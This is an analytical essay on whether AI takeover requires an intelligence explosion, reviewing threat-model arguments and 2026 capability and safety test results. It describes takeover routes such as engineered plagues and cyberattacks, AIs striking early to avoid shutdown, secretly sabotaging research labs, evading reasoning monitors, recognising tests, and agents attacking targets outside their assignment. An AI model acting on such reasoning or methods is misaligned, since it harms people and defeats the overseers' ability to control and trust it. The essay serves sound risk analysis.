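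Thorstad's case is stronger, and it seems right as an argument against the bottom row of the table. Bostrom needed recalcitrance to fall steadily over a huge range, and he had little evidence that it would. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is far more sympathetic to the idea of an explosion, but it also finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. However, it identifies a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, so rejecting the bottom row does not require accepting the middle one.

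AI progress could speed up even if improvements become harder to find, because each improvement could add to the research capacity available for finding the next. Whether it would add enough to outweigh the growing difficulty is an empirical question. Drug companies and chip factories are poor guides to the answer because their products don't do research.

In 2024 Thorstad asked for any plausible measure of ability on which AI improves exponentially, and said that nobody had produced one. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, looks like what he asked for. It grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But it doesn't measure general intelligence, and companies spent far more on each new model over the same period, which fits Thorstad's prediction that progress will need ever larger inputs.

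He is also arguing against a specific claim, the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. This is a good reply to someone who thinks takeover needs a thousandfold gain, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks a twofold or tenfold gain would be enough. Nobody has a convincing way to say how large a gain takeover needs.

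### A conservative argument for height

Some of the people who popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement now say that speed was never their main reason for discussing it. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) responds to critics who saw MIRI's long interest in the subject as a sign of poor judgement.

His defence is historical. Around 2008, he says, most people either ignored advanced AI or thought it couldn't far exceed human ability. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace even after machines joined the research. The economist Robin Hanson held that human power lies in our accumulated culture, so no single superintelligence could surpass the rest of humanity. It was useful to answer such people by pointing out that a machine good at designing machines would have an obvious way to improve further.

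Soares calls this argument conservative because it assumes so little, showing that machines would overtake us even if they had no other advantage. He says that events went further than the argument required, since AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, surpassed human players without redesigning itself.

Soares thinks that if the first general AI has a complex and messy mind, it might work out how to build microscopic machines that could kill everyone before it works out how to improve that mind. In his view, the decade to 2022 brought the realisation that people might "fumble their way" to an AI capable of such things before it had done much self-improvement. He still thinks it plausible that self-improvement plays an important early part.

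On this account, self-improvement shows that AI can far surpass humans, and it may have nothing to do with how the takeover happens. This is a little too simple, because Soares gives the old argument's conclusion as the claim that a sufficiently smart AI will "rapidly" improve until it leaves humans in the dust, which is also a claim about speed. AlphaZero is also weak evidence about how capable AI can become in general, for the same reason that AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence about speed.

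A commenter on the post raises a more awkward objection: MIRI intended to build a seed AI when it was still called the Singularity Institute. According to the commenter, this plan was on its website in about 2006. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky joked that it was the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The plan to build a seed AI suggests that the organisation saw the idea as more than a debating point. The commenter concludes that the post at best distorts the history by leaving this out.

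The commenter is right about the omission, though the two accounts overlap more than the tone suggests. In the same post, Soares says seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off. Nothing in AI worked well in 2003, so it was reasonable to think that people would have to understand intelligence to make progress, and that anyone who understood it could build a small, clean program and let it take over the work. Soares also accepts that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. As late as January 2015, he put the chance that it would reach general AI between 10% and 40%.

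Self-improvement was probably both an argument that AI could become highly capable, which has held up, and a forecast of how it would get there, which has done badly. This doesn't settle whether today's case for takeover needs self-improvement. But people often keep a conclusion after losing one of its premises, so there is reason to check that the case has been rebuilt without it.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

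In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. In the original version of her review for *Asterisk*, Clara Collier wrote that the book barely mentioned the intelligence explosion, let alone defended it, although the idea was "load-bearing for everything that follows".

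Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, disagrees. He works at MIRI and says one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing that its argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He goes through the argument's premises, using a summary by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford: superintelligence is possible and will come eventually; developers grow AI minds instead of designing them, so the minds are alien and nobody can specify their values; training an AI to be nice will not reliably make it nice; nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to want power; and people get only one chance to get the values right.

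Harms thinks the first four of these have nothing to do with the speed of takeoff. An AI that took thirty years to reach superhuman ability could still have strange goals and still want power. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the fictional takeover in their book around an AI, Sable, that has nothing like an intelligence explosion until it already controls the planet. He also does not think that fast growth implies a single winner, since several AIs might take off in parallel, which the book also allows.

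Harms guesses that the real disagreement is about the remaining claim, that we get only one chance. He compares a superintelligence to an asteroid spotted late. We may know a great deal about spacecraft, and all of it may be relevant, but we still get one attempt to deflect the asteroid, because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, we can learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but that gives us no experience with an AI that would succeed.

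Clara Collier replied in the comments that she should have been more careful. Her drafts had distinguished between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, but she had chosen the most extreme wording, which she agreed was inaccurate. The current version of her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), refers to fast takeoff instead and reports Yudkowsky's answer that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff either.

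Collier still thinks he is wrong, but on a narrower point. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that current safety techniques will certainly fail, not just that they might, and in her view this requires a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. If the dangerous system is only somewhat more capable than its predecessors, what engineers learned from those predecessors might be enough. Without a discontinuity, she considers the book's conclusion perhaps plausible but far from certain. She would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of disaster.

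She also objects to Harms's definition of the dangerous system as one that can take over the world. She argues that no particular level of intelligence makes a system able to do that, because it depends on what the people and other AIs around it do. There could be a wide range of capability levels at which AI outperforms human experts but cannot defeat everyone. She doubts, for example, that it could design a biological weapon without many slow experiments.

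Another commenter agreed with her about the single chance and argued further that, without a fast takeoff in one system, there is never a particular "it" that people must get right. AI systems would slowly take on more responsibility, as genetically enhanced humans might if each generation were a little abler than the last. Developers would release imperfect systems, see what went wrong and fix the next version. Someone else answered that the claim was only about the first attempt at a system so powerful that a mistake could make people lose control of the world. To reject that claim, one has to argue that no such attempt will ever occur, because people could contain every failure along the way.

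For most of this exchange, Collier and Harms are discussing different roles that self-improvement could play in the argument. Harms's first four premises concern how capable AI could become and whether it would have a motive to take over, and he is right that neither requires an intelligence explosion. Collier is concerned with the claim that we would have only one chance, as was the commenter who added locality to it. Speed comes up mainly as a reason to think that earlier systems would teach us nothing.

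"One chance" is also ambiguous. It can mean that we couldn't undo a failure, or that we would have no relevant experience beforehand. A heart transplant patient has one chance in the first sense, even if her surgeon has done four hundred transplants. Harms's asteroid shows that we'd have one chance in that same sense, which is true of any irreversible disaster and doesn't depend on self-improvement. Collier's point is about experience. A rapid intelligence explosion would mean that we had only worked with AIs very different from the ones we needed to control.

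That experience can mislead for reasons unrelated to speed. Harms mentions that an AI too weak to take over has no reason to try, so the first system that could succeed may also be the first to plan for it. Another commenter in the thread describes a monitor that reads everything a model writes but doesn't understand sarcasm. Once the model learns sarcasm, the monitor can no longer understand it, although the model has hardly become more capable. These cases show that a gradual rise in capability could still leave people with bad evidence, but not that it must, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires.

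Collier's original charge is therefore wrong, but her narrower one is right. Takeover is a danger even without an intelligence explosion, but the claim that it is nearly certain depends on something that would make all earlier experience useless, and an explosion is the clearest candidate.

### Whether refuting the explosion would refute the risk

Benthall comes close to saying that ruling out an intelligence explosion would rule out AI takeover. After arguing that an explosion is very unlikely, he suggests that people worried about AI turn to other questions, such as who controls data. But the premise he takes from Bostrom is that a system that undergoes an explosion will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. This leaves open whether a system could gain that advantage without an explosion. His argument therefore addresses only one route to disaster, which isn't enough to support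 his general advice about AI risk.

Thorstad is more careful. He thinks doubting the singularity hypothesis is a promising way to resist Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument in particular, and he commends writers who have tried to do without the hypothesis. He mentions Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 argument, in which the AI lacks the superpowers Bostrom describes but has more ordinary powers, such as hacking skill, money, social influence, the ability to coordinate, and access to weapons.

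The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar argument from four premises in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). First, the pace of recent progress and the level AI has already reached suggest that by 2100 people will be able to build an AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity. Second, if they can build it, they will, because of competition and poor coordination. Third, somebody will build a misaligned one, because it is hard to give an AI the goals its designers intend and many different groups may build powerful AI. Fourth, that AI will try to disempower humanity, since doing so would serve a wide range of goals. Dung concludes that if the AI can disempower humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

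None of the four premises mentions self-improvement. The argument requires AI capable enough to defeat humanity, but it doesn't matter whether AI gets there through a feedback loop or through decades of human research. Locality, where one project pulls far ahead of the rest, would if anything weaken the argument. Bostrom sees the danger in such a project, whereas for Dung a larger number of developers makes it more likely that one of them gets the goals wrong. The third premise still depends implicitly on whether developers get a second chance. If they could learn steadily from the mistakes of weaker systems, a hard technical problem might become easier before it mattered.

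Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind face three hurdles that the older argument did not. First, if AI grows more slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond, so it is harder to see how one system could take control of everything. Second, if AI is less powerful, someone has to explain how it could do enormous damage. He says that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, and that Carlsmith has not argued at length that hacking and money would achieve more. Third, if the danger is decades away, it may make sense to leave the problem to future people with more knowledge and money.

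The hurdle about damage is the hardest to clear, though the nuclear comparison is not quite fair. Unlike a warhead, an AI could respond to whatever the survivors tried next, and it could take control without killing everyone. But it would need to be very capable to respond better than billions of people do, so the objection comes back to how capable an AI must be to take over. The hurdle about rivals matters less for Dung's argument, which assumes many developers from the start, but he then needs to explain why the other AIs don't stop the misaligned one. The advice to wait has held up worst, given how fast METR's estimates have risen.

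How much it would matter to refute the intelligence explosion also depends on whether the worry is about takeover or about fast takeover. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 20% chance this century, and thinks the chance of takeover is 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate for takeover is 10%, made up of 6% with an explosion and 4% without. If Thorstad convinces her that there will be no explosion, her estimate falls by half, to 5%.

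Her estimate for fast takeover, by contrast, falls by about 85% without the explosion, from 6.8% to 1%, if every takeover after an explosion would be fast but only one in five of the others would be. Whether she should accept the 1% depends on that one-in-five figure, which covers every way of taking over quickly without an explosion. Dung's premises cannot help her estimate it, because they would be just as true of a takeover that lasted from 2060 to 2095.

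## Whether an AI could take power before it could improve itself

The chance of a fast takeover without an intelligence explosion depends partly on which abilities AI acquires first. An AI has to be very good at AI research before it can set off an explosion, and very good at several other things before it can overpower humanity. If it becomes good enough at the other things first, it can skip the self-improvement phase.

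Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, argues that this could happen. His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI starts an intelligence explosion when it is better than human researchers at building AI, by a sufficient margin, and has a motive to do so.
2. An AI gains a decisive strategic advantage when it is better than humanity at steering the world towards its goals, again by a sufficient margin.
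3. Some tasks are much harder for AI, relative to people, than others are, so an AI need not cross both thresholds at the same time.
4. There is no strong reason to be confident that taking over the world is harder for AI than starting an explosion.
5. So an AI might be able to take over before it could start an explosion.

Step 1 describes a research threshold, and step 2 describes a takeover threshold. If an AI crosses the research threshold first, Mennen expects an intelligence explosion, followed soon by a decisive advantage, much as in Bostrom's four phases.

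The argument depends on step 4, and Mennen's support for it is weaker now than when he wrote. In 2017 AI could not program AI well, so he thought it would not be surprising if this task proved extremely hard for machines. Nine years later, Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Mennen also sketches two ways takeover could come first. A system somewhat better than people in a few fields might find a weakness that no human would think of. Or it might be so good at another branch of engineering, perhaps building machines molecule by molecule, that its machines outcompeted people, if it could get the materials. These sketches are enough to support his conclusion, which is only that takeover *might* come first, but they don't show how likely that is.

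Step 1 also needs a qualification. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, an AI could be better than every human researcher without causing an intelligence explosion, and it might reach the takeover threshold through steady progress instead. So the order depends on how fast that difficulty rises as well as on what AI is good at.

### How good an AI would have to be

Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a hard takeoff, in which an AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people, would be sufficient for rapidly gaining a decisive advantage but is not necessary. He thinks earlier writers concentrated on hard takeoff because assuming an AI vastly better than people at everything let them avoid the difficult question of which of its skills would beat which human defences.

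Without that assumption, at least one of the AI's offensive abilities has to overcome the corresponding defence. Sotala imagines an AI with moderate skill in logistics and production, whose skill at biological warfare exceeds the world's ability to defend itself. It releases plagues that wreck human society, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure and occupy what people have abandoned. This AI might be unremarkable at mathematics or at designing AI.

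A small edge might be enough if attack is easier than defence. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that attackers usually benefit from a new technology before defenders do, and adds that a defender has to succeed every time while an attacker has to succeed only once. But Schneier also says, in the passage Sotala quotes, that society mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system. He worries, reasonably, that this might change as technology advances, but the historical record he describes favours defenders in the long run.

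An AI that destroyed civilisation would also have to keep itself running afterwards. If it depended on power stations that people operate, killing the operators would cut off its own power. Sotala allows one exception, which is that an AI might take the risk if it expected people to shut it down anyway. In a comment on the post, Vadim Kosoy points out that infrastructure will become more automated over time, which makes it easier for an AI to do without people and gives it more systems to attack. The takeover threshold could therefore fall without any improvement in the AI.

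The threshold also depends on the AI's goals. An AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi could accept any number of deaths, but one that cares about the happiness of people now alive would need a gentler method, which might require more sophisticated abilities.

Sotala and Mennen seem to disagree about how quickly an AI could gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion. Mennen expects it to take much longer than with one, whereas Sotala thinks it could happen quickly. Both could be right, since an AI could spend several years acquiring a skill and then use it within a week. To prevent its use, people would have to recognise the skill as dangerous and act before that week began.

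### Acting before victory is certain

Sotala later proposed a lower bar than a decisive advantage. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), he says an AI has a *major strategic advantage* if its superiority, in technology or otherwise, is enough to threaten a catastrophe, meaning serious worldwide damage with at least ten million deaths. He thinks social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare could provide such an advantage, and he calls them crucial capabilities. In the published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he says they could emerge anywhere between today's narrow AI and full superintelligence.

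Sotala argues that competition could lead an AI to attack before it is likely to win. Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of taking over if it struck today and a 30% chance if it waited a year, but there is an 80% chance that a rival AI will strike in the meantime and ruin its plans. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to strike now. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several escaped systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

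An AI with a major strategic advantage may still be unable to take over. It could kill ten million people and leave the survivors firmly in control and more determined to stay there. Sotala thinks such a disaster could make later ones more likely by weakening institutions and making it harder for countries to coordinate. But a takeover that came about this way would have several stages, might be carried out by a different AI, and need not be fast.

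Sotala also questions the assumption that an AI must escape from its makers. They might release it to make money, because they trust it, or because they are desperate. It might also stay confined while its owners do whatever it advises. In one of his scenarios, Google becomes ever more powerful by following a strategy AI's advice, while code the AI has written secretly sabotages other firms' AI projects. The AI gains a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion because it has the money, staff and legal standing of a very large company behind it.

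### Reasons for either order

There are good reasons to expect AI to become capable of improving itself before it becomes capable of taking power. AI research is mostly digital, so an AI with access to chips can do most of it without acting in the physical world. Many of its results can also be scored quickly, and developers can use those scores to train the next model. Anthropic, for example, times Claude's version of some training code. Developers have an enormous financial incentive to make AI good at this work, while no company is known to be training a model to take over the world.

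Unlike AI research, taking power would require the AI to keep its plans secret and acquire some means of acting in the physical world, and it would probably have to succeed at its first serious attempt. A failed experiment wastes some of a research team's computing time, but a failed coup would probably lead people to shut the AI down and supervise every other AI much more closely. The AI would also face more opposition, since the research threshold is set relative to a few thousand specialists and the takeover threshold relative to everyone else on Earth.

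That comparison overstates humanity's strength, because eight billion people do not defend themselves as a team. An attacker who finds one unguarded weakness doesn't have to be cleverer than all of them. An AI working in secret also has a reason to prefer takeover to self-improvement. Training a leading model takes so much hardware that a rogue AI would struggle to hide it from the people who pay for the electricity. Breaking into a computer or deceiving an official takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

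In 2017, commenters on Mennen's post objected that the defenders would have AI too. One argued that if progress stalled near human level, companies would sell many such systems all over the world, so no single AI would dominate. Another thought that defeating strategists who used narrow AI would require considerably superhuman ability, which would take a long time to reach without an intelligence explosion.

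The engineer Eric Drexler expects that before high-level AI arrives, there will be AI that could be strategically decisive when used by ingenious, well-funded people. The wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes him calling the alternative "extremely implausible". If he is right, the first AI able to seize power by itself will appear in a world that has already changed a great deal. Governments may have strengthened their defences, or some group may already have used AI to take over, leaving that group as the AI's only opponent.

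On balance, an AI working for its developers is more likely to cross the research threshold first, mainly because they are trying hard to get it there. The case for the reverse order is stronger for an AI that has to work alone and in secret. But even if the research threshold usually comes first, the takeover threshold might come only a little later. Because an explosion takes time, an AI could cross the research threshold in March and the takeover threshold in May, with the explosion still in its early stages. In a companion post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala argues that the routes to a decisive advantage are not mutually exclusive. An AI that had gradually become powerful could later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

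### An AI's own alignment problem

Mennen briefly mentions that an AI might choose not to improve itself if it could build a more intelligent successor but could not make sure that the successor shared its preferences. He thinks this unlikely for an AI with an explicit description of its preferences, but humans and most present AI systems lack one.

The law professor Peter Salib made the idea into a full argument. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the standard case for fearing superintelligence: a capable system can have almost any goal, almost any goal gives it reasons to seek power, and alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its maker intends, is hard. He then observes that all of this remains true when the maker is an AI. (He treats talk of what AIs want or fear as a metaphor. They need only behave as if they had such states.)

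Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips builds a more capable successor and copies its own goal into it. If the goal rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same steel, and the successor will have the advantage.

The AI could avoid this by having both systems work towards a single shared score. But Salib argues that the AI may not care about the score. Training rewards a system for anything that goes along with success, so the system can learn to value the wrong thing, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, including the useless ones, before it opened the last chest. Similarly, the paper clip AI may have learned to value bending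 metal into clips, while its successor, trained on the same score, may learn to value casting them. The successor would make more clips, but the original would regard the result as a disaster.

The AI can't simply copy its real values either, because they are spread across billions of weights that it can't interpret any better than its makers can. So Salib concludes that it would face roughly the same alignment problem as people do.

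Whether an AI would notice the danger of improving itself depends on the order in which three abilities develop: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and aligning a successor the hardest, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

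This ranking assumes that people and AIs find the same things difficult. Salib admits that he needs something like a single scale of general ability, and he cites the steady improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as evidence for one. Mennen's argument instead depends on an AI being able to be brilliant at one task and poor at another that people find about as hard. The two arguments are compatible if the scale is rough, but someone who relies heavily on either should have doubts about the other.

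A common reply to Salib is that many improvements would not threaten an AI's goals. It could run on faster chips, write better tools, or copy itself and delete the copies when they finished a task. In response to some of these cases, Salib says that an exact copy of an AI that wants to bend metal *itself* is still a competitor, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. He accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but points out that building a chip factory is hard to hide and that an AI running much faster might develop new priorities.

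His answers address copies and chip factories better than they address software. The efficiency gains behind a labour explosion, for example, wouldn't change an AI's goals, because it would keep running the same weights. The argument therefore gives an AI a reason to avoid training a new mind, but much less reason to avoid other kinds of self-improvement.

The other main reply is that developers will improve the AI whatever it prefers. *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025), a post on an online forum, raises a version of Salib's worry, that an AI clever enough to improve itself without changing its goals would already be clever enough to take over. One commenter agreed but found this no comfort, because companies would have their AIs do the research as soon as they could. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, becomes dangerous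 in much this way, before it has solved its own alignment problem.

Another commenter argued that if 99 out of 100 AI agents refuse to build a successor that might not share their goals, the hundredth will build it. KvmanThinking answered that almost any agent with goals would want to preserve them, but others questioned whether present systems have such stable goals. A coding agent told to speed up a piece of chip software does so without asking whether the software will one day train its rival. AI companies now use their models in much this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

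Salib says that humans might push AI past human level directly, and that AIs might coordinate to stop them by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code and producing false results. He presents this as a way AIs might save us from building superintelligence. But an AI that could secretly sabotage every leading laboratory for years would already have much of what it needs to take over, including secrecy, hacking skill and power over its developers' decisions.

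An AI that refuses to improve itself could also attempt a takeover sooner. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running an old model once they build a better one. An AI that can't safely improve itself, and will probably be shut down if it waits, is much like Sotala's desperate AIs. It would have to act with the abilities it already had, and so would probably fail.

### The thresholds in 2026

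Some of the best public evidence on the abilities that takeover would require comes from cybersecurity tests. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous abilities. It was the first model to do so. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general aim.

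Expert testers had GPT-6 Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a single web file let it run commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control in 53.5% of attempts on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Infobae also reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved.

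A model that is able to attack might never do so unasked, and tests of whether models do so conflict. OpenAI tested its models with traps based on a July incident in which agents taking one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of trials, and Astra did so in none. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that this version completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score on the developer's own test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

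In a June preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report experiments in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

OpenAI has been slightly slower to rate its models High in AI self-improvement than in cybersecurity. No major developer was known to have declared that a model had crossed a threshold for AI research until OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026. As thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, one level below Critical, and called it the first of its publicly released models to do so. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity nine months earlier, in February.

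The ratings support Mennen's step 3, since the same model has reached different levels in different fields: Critical in cybersecurity, a skill useful for takeover, but only High in AI research. They don't settle the wider question in Mennen's favor, because a company chose the levels separately for each kind of risk, and High in one need not be equivalent to High in another. A Critical rating in cybersecurity also doesn't mean that a model can overpower humanity, or even a well-run bank.

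OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the research threshold may be near. On 22 November he warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of new AI as early as 2027, and that methods for understanding and monitoring models might not keep pace, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Other evidence suggests that AI still has some way to go. Researchers working on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea, though for GPT-6.2 Astra some of them described developing ideas together with the company's coding assistant.

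### From component skills to a takeover

None of the cyber or persuasion results shows that an AI could take over, because a takeover would require combining many skills against opponents who respond. If a plan has ten independent steps that must all work, an AI with a 70% chance of success at each step has about a 3% chance of completing the plan. At 90% per step, its chance is about 35%, and at 99% it is about 90%.

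These figures are a reason for scepticism about today's systems, but also a reason not to expect much warning from component tests. Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% turns a plan that usually fails into one that usually works, though it may look like a small final gain on a nearly solved benchmark. The ability to take over could therefore appear quite suddenly, even if every skill behind it improved smoothly and AI did nothing to speed up its own development.

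The multiplication is only a rough guide. An AI could retry some steps, such as breaking into a browser, where a failed attempt may look like an ordinary crash, but it couldn't retry others, such as asking an official to do something plainly illegal. Failures also tend to be correlated, since an AI that misunderstands how governments react to emergencies would probably make the same mistake at several points in its plan.

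Tests also differ from a real takeover attempt in ways that mostly favour the AI. A test target doesn't call in help after the first attack, and the company running the test supplies the computing power. Someone who has agreed to talk to an AI about a charity is in a different position from a general deciding whether to follow an unusual order. The real world may sometimes be easier, though. Many hospitals and town councils have worse security than the browser that Astra broke, and an AI could spend months gaining one person's trust, while an experiment usually ends the same day.

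Being good at individual research tasks doesn't make an AI able to do research either, for similar reasons. An AI that can monitor a training run may not be able to decide which model to train. But companies can close that gap by having AI attempt whole research projects repeatedly and seeing what goes wrong. An AI can't rehearse a whole takeover except in simulation, and anyone who ran the simulation would need to know in advance how the world would react.

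Sotala argued that how skilled an AI must be to be dangerous depends on how strong the defences are. This makes the cyber results hard to interpret, because the same models can find flaws for attackers and for the people who fix them. OpenAI is giving defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber skills through a programme called Daybreak Blue. If defenders repair most of the flaws before anyone else can exploit them, Astra's abilities might leave the world safer. But repairs take time, and owners of old equipment often never make them.

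### Containment and other consequences

Mennen thinks the order of the thresholds should affect how people respond to the risk. An AI that tried to take over without an explosion would exceed human ability by a smaller margin, so its attempt would be more likely to fail, and containment (restricting what an AI can reach and do) would be more useful against it. He considers containment nearly hopeless after an explosion, though he thinks it might be worth trying to interrupt an explosion as it begins.

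He also expects takeover without an explosion to be easier to foresee, because the AI's abilities would not rise suddenly. People could deal with it at the last minute, he argues, so those working far in advance should concentrate on explosions. This made some sense in 2017, but it is less helpful now that both thresholds may be close. The ten-step example also suggests that a slow rise in component skills doesn't guarantee a clear warning.

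Mennen thinks alignment would also be easier in this case, because people would be more likely to notice a mistake in time to correct it, and a less powerful system would be less able to exploit the difference between the goals people gave it and the goals they meant to give it. He therefore suggests that it may be worth trying to make an explosion less likely before the first AI gains a decisive advantage. One way to do this is to build an AI without an explicit description of its preferences, since its own alignment problem is more likely to put it off self-improvement. But such an AI is probably also harder for people to align.

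After a commenter raised the point, he added that a slower route to power would make it more likely that several AIs gained a decisive advantage over humans, though not necessarily over each other. In that case, a laboratory that perfectly contained its own system would remove only part of the danger.

The claim that holds up best is that containment would work better against a modestly superhuman AI than against a vastly superhuman one, but that leaves open whether it would work well enough. OpenAI's restrictions did not stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were presumably far from being able to take over the world. OpenAI believes, from later tests, that the safeguards it had on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, and it has since added stronger ones. However, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that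 read its reasoning, according to thezvi, and it shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested.

Containment also assumes that people want to keep the AI contained, but in several of Sotala's scenarios they let it out because it is useful. A company that has given an AI its customers' data, its bank accounts and the authority to sign contracts can still monitor it, but has given up most of the restrictions that would have made a weaker opponent manageable. To keep Mennen's advantage, developers would have to limit an AI's access while it still seemed harmless, and accept the loss of business.

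## Hardware overhang as a source of sudden capability

What an AI can do depends on its skill and on how much hardware it runs on, and people can change the amount of hardware much faster than the skill. A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computing hardware much larger than a new AI method needs. With an overhang, developers could scale up the first working system at once, from one copy to thousands or from human speed to many times human speed. No one, including the system itself, would have to improve it.

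The size of an overhang is the ratio of the compute available to the compute a new method needs. Suppose a method needs 500 chips to do the work of one good engineer, and its owner can put 500,000 chips on it within a week. The ratio is a thousand, so the owner could run a thousand of these engineers, or fewer that think faster, or spend a few months training a larger version that might be cleverer. If the method needed 400,000 chips, the owner could run only one engineer.

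AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, draws the same contrast in *Hardware overhang*. If the software arrives when hardware is already plentiful, many powerful systems will probably exist as soon as one does. If the software arrives first, the early systems will be expensive and stay rare. The chips don't have to be idle beforehand, as long as their owners can divert them. For example, a data centre running a chatbot for customers could switch to the new system within a day.

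People also use the term in other ways. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that friends who were asked what it meant most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. It calls this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. It prefers to use the term to mean that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much bigger. A company might have no room to expand its training runs and still have a huge surplus of hardware for running the finished model.

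### Early and late arrivals

Bostrom gave cheap hardware as one reason to expect a rapid takeoff, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. A few years earlier, Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, had asked when such a surplus would exist. They started from a forecast by several AI researchers. According to Sandberg's summary in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), these researchers expected Moore's law to provide cheap processors as powerful as a brain by about 2040, followed by human-level AI within thirty years and then an intelligence explosion.

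They doubted that cheap processors would lead to AI so reliably. Computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Perhaps progress was limited by a lack of ideas, which come slowly however many people look for them. Sandberg thought 10,000 people working for one year probably could not accomplish more than 1,000 working for ten.

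If ideas are the bottleneck to human-level AI, hardware will keep getting cheaper until they are found. Suppose a computer able to run human-level AI became affordable in 2040, its price halved every 18 months, and the missing idea came in 2055. The price would have halved ten times by then, so the money that once bought one such computer would buy about a thousand. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, the first human-level AI will need roughly the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving no surplus. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AI would take off gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late, after decades of disappointment.

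Salamon (2011) also argued that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time somebody writes the first human-level AI, hardware that can run it at far more than human speed may already exist.

The overhang argument is strongest if the missing software is a single idea. If it is many smaller ideas, each one makes existing computers a little more useful, and people use each improvement as it arrives. Capability can then grow without a sudden jump, even if hardware far exceeds what the best possible software would need.

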